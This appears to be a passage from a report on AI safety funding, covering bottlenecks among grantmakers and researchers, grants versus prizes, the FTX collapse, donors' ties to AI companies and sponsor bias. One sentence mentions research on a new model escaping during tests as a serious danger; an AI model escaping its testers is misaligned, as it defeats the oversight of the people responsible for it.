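Coefficient Giving launched its call for founders in the same month that it named staff time as its main limit. Its *Project Tailwind* says instead that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". Both can be true if grantmakers can find more founders by spending longer on the search. Muehlhauser argues in a footnote that they can, and says that much of his team's success has come from people outside its usual networks. But searching longer helps only while there are suitable people left to find.

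*What's wrong with grantmaking?* suggests that people who can work out what the field needs are hard to find too. They usually have important jobs already and rarely want to leave them. Applicants to an open call are expected both to spot what is missing and to be able to build it, and many people can do only one of these. A funder could instead pay one person to write a plan, then recruit another to carry it out. Project Tailwind similarly publishes a list of initiatives it wants founders to take on.

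Experienced researchers may be in short supply next. Extrapolating from a 2025 headcount gives roughly 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety. The $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 comes to $1.3 million for each of them, several times a typical salary. Some of that money is for later years and some will pay for computing. The rest has to go towards bringing in new people or raising the pay of those already there.

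The effect of larger salary budgets depends on how many more researchers higher pay attracts. If a 10% rise in pay brings in about 5% more qualified people, a 50% increase in salary budgets raises pay by about 31% and the number of researchers by only 14%. If the same rise in pay brings in about 20% more people, the budget increase raises the number of researchers by 31% and pay by 14%. The second case is more likely for junior staff, whom the field can recruit from university courses, than for people who can lead a research team.

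An organisation's absorptive capacity is the amount of extra money it can spend before each additional dollar does much less good. Kairos, a nonprofit that supports university AI safety groups and other training, is testing its own. Coefficient gave it $50 million for two years. Kairos doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. If nobody leaves, half its staff will then have worked there for less than six months, and three-quarters for less than a year. Such growth can work, but the remaining quarter will spend much of their time training everyone else. Kairos could also ease the shortage of researchers at other groups, though the people it trains will take years to become senior.

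Computing power is a different kind of limit because money can buy it. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. A group that needs more computing can therefore use more money without hiring anyone. Access to a company's unreleased models is harder to buy because the company can refuse. If it does, more grantmakers or more money won't make experiments that depend on those models possible.

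### What acceptance rates leave open

A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that money is short, though people cite it as proof when programmes fund fewer than one application in ten, as many do. Suppose two funds each receive 1,000 applications and make 50 grants, an acceptance rate of 5%. If the first received only 50 good applications, it has funded everything worth funding. If the second received 500, it could spend ten times as much on good applications.

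The quality of the best rejected projects is more informative. Grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed at least 58 projects that they didn't fund, which suggests that money limited that round, if the reviewers were right about them. Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applications to SFF in 2021, but by 2024 he found plenty, and in 2025 still more, many of them growing beyond what SFF could support. That is one judge's opinion, and his standards may have changed, but it counts against the idea that the field has run out of projects.

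The training programme MATS admits 4–7% of its applicants, according to a statement by Berger that Hazell quotes. So plenty of people want to enter AI safety research, but many of those MATS rejects may be unsuited to it, and those it accepts need experienced researchers to teach them.

### Counting the hours

Supporters of prizes and advance market commitments (AMCs) argue that pull funding avoids the shortage of grantmakers, because the funder names a result and doesn't have to investigate every team. But somebody still has to write the standard, look for loopholes, screen the entries and judge the results.

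This comparison uses a budget of $10 million, about the size of the round announced in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Most grants in that round would be between $100,000 and $2 million, and the first application should take under an hour. Suppose a similar round attracts 200 applications and makes 20 grants averaging $500,000, a prize attracts 200 entries, and ten products compete for an AMC. The hours below are rough guesses.

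| Funder's work | Grant round | Prize with a judging panel | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the call, rules or standard | 100 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Looking for loopholes | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| First screening | 100 (30 minutes each) | 200 (one hour each) | 20 (two hours each) |
| Close assessment | 800 (40 applicants, 20 hours each) | 1,000 (20 entries, five judges, ten hours each) | 600 (four products, five judges, 30 hours each) |
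| Contracts, follow-up and disputes | 200 | 100 | 600 |
| Total hours | 1,200 | 2,600 | 3,020 |

On these guesses, pull funding takes more than twice as much of the funder's labour. A prize that a computer can score would need far fewer hours of judging, but the organisers would have to write its rules even more carefully.

The comparison changes with a budget of $100 million, where pull funding can save a great deal of labour. A grant round of that size needs about 11,100 hours if it still makes $500,000 grants and funds the same share of applicants. A prize can keep the same rules, so it needs only 3,900 hours even if screening, judging and administration take twice as long. The AMC needs 4,240 hours under the same assumption. Most of the saving comes from making fewer decisions per dollar, which a grantmaker can also do by making larger grants. A foundation that made 20 grants of $5 million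 would need only about 1,200 hours.

Funders also differ greatly in how carefully they judge grants. If SFF's twelve judges each worked 90 hours in 2026, three times what SFF had told them to expect, they spent 1,080 hours on recommendations worth $63 million. Lightcone Commons sets aside 2% of grants for evaluators, or $200,000 on $10 million. At $75 an hour, that would buy nearly 2,700 hours of evaluation, more than twice the total hours for the grant round in the table.

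Prizes also take up researchers' time. Suppose 20 teams of three people each work on the prize for six months, or about 1,000 hours a person. If a third of their work repeats what another team has done, they waste 20,000 hours, nearly eight times what the organisers spent. A prize therefore works well when grantmakers are scarce and researchers are plentiful. If experienced researchers are the main shortage, a prize uses up the time the field is shortest of, unless most entrants come from outside the field.

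AI tools could save some of the hours that these funding methods need, but most would remain. A tool that did all the first screening would save about 8% of the hours in the grant round or the prize, and less than 1% in the AMC. If it also halved the time for close assessment, total hours would fall by 42% for the grant round, 27% for the prize and 11% for the AMC. But a tool that reads proposals can't easily replace a conversation with an applicant's former colleagues. Applicants can use AI too, and if that raises the number of applications from 200 to 1,000, the tool may only keep up with the extra work. It would also be risky for every funder to use the same tool, because applicants it wrongly rejected would have nowhere else to apply.

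### What happened when other fields grew

The best-known warning about rapid funding growth comes from American medical research. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, then largely stopped increasing it, and inflation began to reduce its value. Universities had meanwhile built laboratories and hired researchers who needed grants. The share of applications that the NIH funded fell from roughly 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen concluded that the sudden rise and stop caused serious adjustment problems, especially for young scientists, and that steadier growth would have been better.

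AI safety is much smaller than medicine and can recruit from the rest of machine learning, so it may be able to grow faster than medicine did. But its funding could also stop more abruptly, because much of it depends on the value of AI shares. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher than that. When FTX collapsed in 2022, some people had already left jobs in the hope of grants from its philanthropic fund. A funder can reduce the damage from such a collapse by holding several years of promised money in safe assets, so that its grantees have time to shrink.

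Funders can avoid bidding for the same few experts by persuading scientists from other subjects to switch. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers measured how hard that is by comparing what NIH calls for research on particular topics asked for with what scientists had worked on before. It took a lot of money to persuade a scientist to move even slightly away from their usual subject. But the calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, whose extra output may have more than covered the added cost.

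This suggests that machine-learning researchers will be cheaper to recruit to AI safety than mathematicians or economists, whose work is usually further from the field. It also suggests that a funder shouldn't reject a call for newcomers only because it is expensive. But Myers studied people who already depended on research grants, and a scientist who fears an AI catastrophe may switch to AI safety for much less money.

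### What to watch in 2027

If Anthropic employees start giving on a large scale in 2027, before funders can hire, the results will help show whether grantmakers or founders are in shorter supply. If grantmakers were the main shortage, money would sit in donors' charitable accounts while good proposals waited for review, and funders that did hire would quickly find new projects as good as their existing ones. If founders were the main shortage, new grantmakers would spend months searching and start few organisations.

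If researchers were scarce, organisations that had already received grants would have unfilled jobs and rising salaries, and would recruit mostly from other safety groups. If access to models were the problem, they would have staff and money but no permission to run their planned experiments. If money were the main limit, funders with more money could pay for projects they had been turning away, and independent reviewers would find these about as good as the projects funded before. Coefficient could gather much of this evidence by asking its grantees every few months about unspent money, vacancies and where their new staff had worked before.

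Hiring at Jacob Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute will help test whether a shortage of researchers limits what money can do. The institute aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 for September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. Reaching 100 would show that money and a famous founder can attract many people from a distant subject, but not that their research is useful. If the institute still has only ten mathematicians that September, a shortage of grantmakers is unlikely to be the reason, because Coefficient funded it quickly.

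## How far the funding depends on a few donors and on AI companies

Coefficient Giving's share of the money from Manifund's thirteen funders is expected to fall from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. Most of that fall depends on the doubtful 2026 figures for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. If the foundation gave nothing to AI safety and Longview moved only $60 million again, Coefficient's share would be 68%.

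Giving by Manifund's thirteen funders was as concentrated in 2025 as if it had come from fewer than two equal-sized funders. The equivalent number will be three in 2026 if the forecasts hold. Economists calculate this number for a market by squaring each firm's share, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the sum. If Coefficient halved its 2026 giving, the other twelve would have to give 59% more to replace the money.

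A large donor can also end a line of work even when the donor is not short of money. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several topics that its advisers would have kept, including research on whether AI systems could be sentient. Longview later raised a private fund for that topic, but Manifund reports that the fund's web page is no longer live.

### What happened when FTX failed

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund with colleagues in February 2022. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes. In early November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX couldn't pay them. The fund's whole staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

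When FTX failed, grantees that had already received its money risked having to return it. US bankruptcy law can let administrators recover money that a failed company gave away in the two years before it filed, and sometimes earlier. The Alignment Research Center chose to return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The administrators went to court for information about $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety. A charity that has to return a full grant after spending part of it on salaries is worse off than if it had never received the grant.

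The FTX Future Fund had also announced an essay contest, with prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its estimates of AI risk. The fund collapsed six weeks before the deadline. Open Philanthropy ran a replacement contest the following year, but its prizes totalled only 15% of the largest prize the Future Fund had offered.

Open Philanthropy, the field's remaining large donor, invited applications from grantees who had lost FTX funding, but it also paused most new commitments in the programmes that covered AI while it assessed the effects of the loss. Falling technology shares had already reduced its own donors' fortune that year.

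A promise to pay later exposes researchers to this risk for longer than a grant does. If there is a chance *h* each year that the donor becomes unable or unwilling to pay, a reward due in *t* years has to be

1 / (1 − *h*)ᵗ

times as large to attract the same team. At 10% a year, a $10 million reward due in three years must rise to $13.7 million. If the team's capital also costs 10% a year, the reward must be $18.3 million.

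Putting the money in trust at the start removes most of this risk. But it might not have saved the FTX contest, because Bankman-Fried was giving away customers' money, and the administrators could have tried to recover it from a trust too. Anyone who plans to spend years working towards a prize therefore has reason to ask where the money came from as well as who holds it.

### Donors who own part of the industry

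The fortunes behind today's AI safety grants look much sounder than FTX's, but most are tied to companies that build AI. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mainly OpenAI shares, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the programme that covers model safety. Moskovitz's fortune comes from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now develops large models. He also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, which Jaan Tallinn led. Eric Schmidt made his money at Google.

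Funders and AI companies also have personal ties. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so some of the journalism about these ties depends on the same donors.

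Critics make two arguments about this dependence, the first of which is about budgets. The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", so that a fall in AI shares would cut the money for auditing when audits are needed most. The claim about money is right for funders who hold AI shares. If half the field's money came from such shares and they lost 80% of their value, the field would lose 40% of its funding. Whether audits would be needed most at that point depends on why the shares fell. There might be less danger to audit if investors had decided that AI was less capable than they thought, but the need for audits would be much greater if a serious accident had frightened them.

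The other argument is that an AI company's wealthy employees can influence research through their choice of which organisations to fund. If most of them like evaluations that fit their employer's own safety policy and dislike campaigns to halt AI development, groups that run such evaluations will be able to hire, while groups that campaign for a halt will struggle. This could happen even if everyone involved is sincere, no donor threatens a grantee and no grantee changes its findings.

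This is plausible, but some current evidence counts against it. Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, yet his stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. In 2025 the fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligent AI. But Tallinn had worried about AI for years before he invested. People whose wealth and careers both come from one AI company may choose differently, and most of them haven't yet given on a large scale.

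A good test of whether donors hold a group's opinions against it would be to compare groups that call for binding limits on AI companies with groups of similar quality that don't, and see whose budgets grow faster after the Anthropic money arrives. Funders would have to share their reviewers' scores, because nobody could tell from budgets alone whether donors passed over a group for its opinions or for its work.

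### How the funders reply

When Smith asked Alexander Berger about the impression that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said that it definitely isn't and that it doesn't have the personal stakes that other players have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that philanthropists are freer to take risks because they don't answer to voters or shareholders. That freedom helps explain why Coefficient could fund AI safety so early, but it also means that nobody outside can replace a donor who uses the money badly.

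Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". By mid-November of that year the stake was worth an estimated $500 million. The couple own no part of OpenAI. The move prevents them from getting richer if Anthropic does well. But if the vehicle has kept the shares, the amount they can give away still rises with Anthropic's share price. In that case, the stake is probably worth billions of dollars by now.

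Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grantmakers to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. Depending on how serious a conflict is, Coefficient's lawyers may have it disclosed to whoever approves the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or remove the grantmaker from the decision. Staff can't trade shares on a restricted list. These rules are sensible, but the published summary doesn't cover the donors' own holdings. Since a typical grant now needs only one active approval besides the investigator's, very few people may see a disclosure.

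A stronger safeguard was announced in October 2026. By default, Coefficient will give its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. It will donate them immediately, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). If Coefficient backs a firm that sells AI monitoring tools and also funds a think tank that wants to make such tools compulsory, the foundation will receive the profit from the shares and spend it on mosquito nets.

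The separation is incomplete because Coefficient was already one of the malaria charity's big donors. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that it was providing $212 million of a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with money from Good Ventures. If the donated shares eventually bring the charity $300 million, and Good Ventures responds by giving it $150 million less than it otherwise would, Good Ventures will have $150 million more for other causes, as if it had kept half the shares. Good Ventures may not cut its giving, since the charity says it could use $4–5 billion of new funding over six years. Coefficient could make a cut less likely by promising to ignore the value of the shares when it decides on malaria grants.

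The rule applies to future shares, so it doesn't cover the older Anthropic stake. It also can't stop an investor from wanting a company to succeed after choosing it and paying for its early growth.

Astralis, the foundation that funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. Manifund reports that Astralis has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and that it planned to raise about $100 million in 2026. A funder can therefore turn down AI company money and still be among the larger ones. But the rule as Manifund describes it doesn't mention outside investors, who may own far more of an AI company than most of its employees do.

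### Funds that AI companies pay for directly

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety. That October it announced an AI Safety Fund of "$10 million+" for independent researchers, with contributions from the four companies, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations.

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes several protections for the fund. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, administered it independently, an advisory committee gave guidance, and results would be public. But the fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed. That rule spared the companies from giving outsiders access to unreleased models. It also excluded research on some of the most serious dangers, such as a new model escaping during tests.

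Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, whose members are AI companies, has run the fund itself since then. The researchers' protection from the companies had depended on one contractor staying in business. Manifund says most of the money went out in 2024 and 2025, but neither organisation gives an exact total. The latest grantees date from December 2025, and the Forum says it will spend what remains on "narrowly-scoped research projects", so the fund appears to be winding down. The fund was also tiny compared with the companies behind it, since $10 million is about 0.01% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale.

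Newer company funds have their own conditions. Mercor, which supplies human experts to train AI models, has promised $5 million for safety research. Start-ups can apply only if they don't sell AI training data, which rules out Mercor's competitors. Mercor may also give part of an award as time from experts on its platform. Both conditions suit Mercor's business, though neither makes the research wrong.

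Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund could be thousands of times larger than either. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* describes it as a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares for each 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline. The fund can't pay for lobbying or political giving, and Anthropic has promised details of the fund's governance later. Unless people outside Anthropic decide who gets the money, an auditor paid by the fund would depend on the company it was auditing.

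### Evidence that sponsors change results

Nobody has measured how funding affects findings in AI safety, but medical researchers have studied the question in their own field for decades. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Standard checks of study quality mostly didn't explain the difference.

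Sponsors can get more favourable results without falsifying anything, for example by testing a drug against too low a dose of its rival or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues looked at company-sponsored trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, and found that the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of them. Trials of the same two drugs could therefore favour opposite drugs, depending on which company sponsored them.

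The closest equivalent in AI is an evaluator whom a company pays to test its model. The company may choose which version the evaluator gets, how long the tests last and what the evaluator may publish. A philanthropist who owns some AI shares has much less direct influence on the result. The medical evidence is therefore a strong reason to worry about company-paid audits and a weaker reason to distrust a university lab with a grant from Coefficient. It also suggests that a judging panel can't fix the problem by reading the finished paper carefully, because a biased choice of test may look sound.

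OpenAI's funding of Epoch AI restricted what Epoch disclosed, but it didn't stop Epoch from publishing a result that was unwelcome to OpenAI. OpenAI paid Epoch to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and had access to most of the problems. Under their agreement, Epoch couldn't reveal OpenAI's role until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying, and Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it published a score of about 10%, far below the 25% or more that OpenAI had announced. Differences in the model, the computing allowed and the set of problems could explain the gap.

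### Which safeguards suit which payments

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent jury | A donor choosing the winners | The donor picks sympathetic jurors or ends the prize |
| Money held in trust | A donor changing their mind or going bankrupt later | Creditors claim money that was never the donor's |
| Pooled fund | One donor leaving | All the donors lose money at once |
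| Public budget | Dependence on rich people and company shares | A new government changes the agenda or cuts the budget |

Ordinary grants, which make up most of the field's money, protect recipients least from donor pressure, because the funder decides whether to renew them. An organisation whose money runs out next spring has a strong reason not to offend its main donor. A three-year grant eases that pressure for the first two years. A prize winner needs no renewal and can criticise the donor freely afterwards, though an entrant may still write to please the jury. An advance market commitment can use both a trust and an independent committee, as the vaccine scheme did, but only if donors can write a usable standard for what qualifies for payment.

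Pooling money from several donors protects a fund well when the donors are independent. Suppose ten donors each supply a tenth of a fund, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide separately, the fund has about a 0.16% chance of losing at least half its money that year. A fund with only one such donor has a 10% chance of losing everything. If all ten donors own the same AI shares and leave when the price collapses, the fund is no safer than if it had one donor.

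Tax money avoids that problem, but governments have their own interests. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or free speech. The US government removed "safety" from its own institute's name the same year. It also proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which co-runs AI Forge, by more than half, though Congress refused most of the cut. A university lab with one grant from the NSF and another from a philanthropist would be unlikely to lose both for the same reason.
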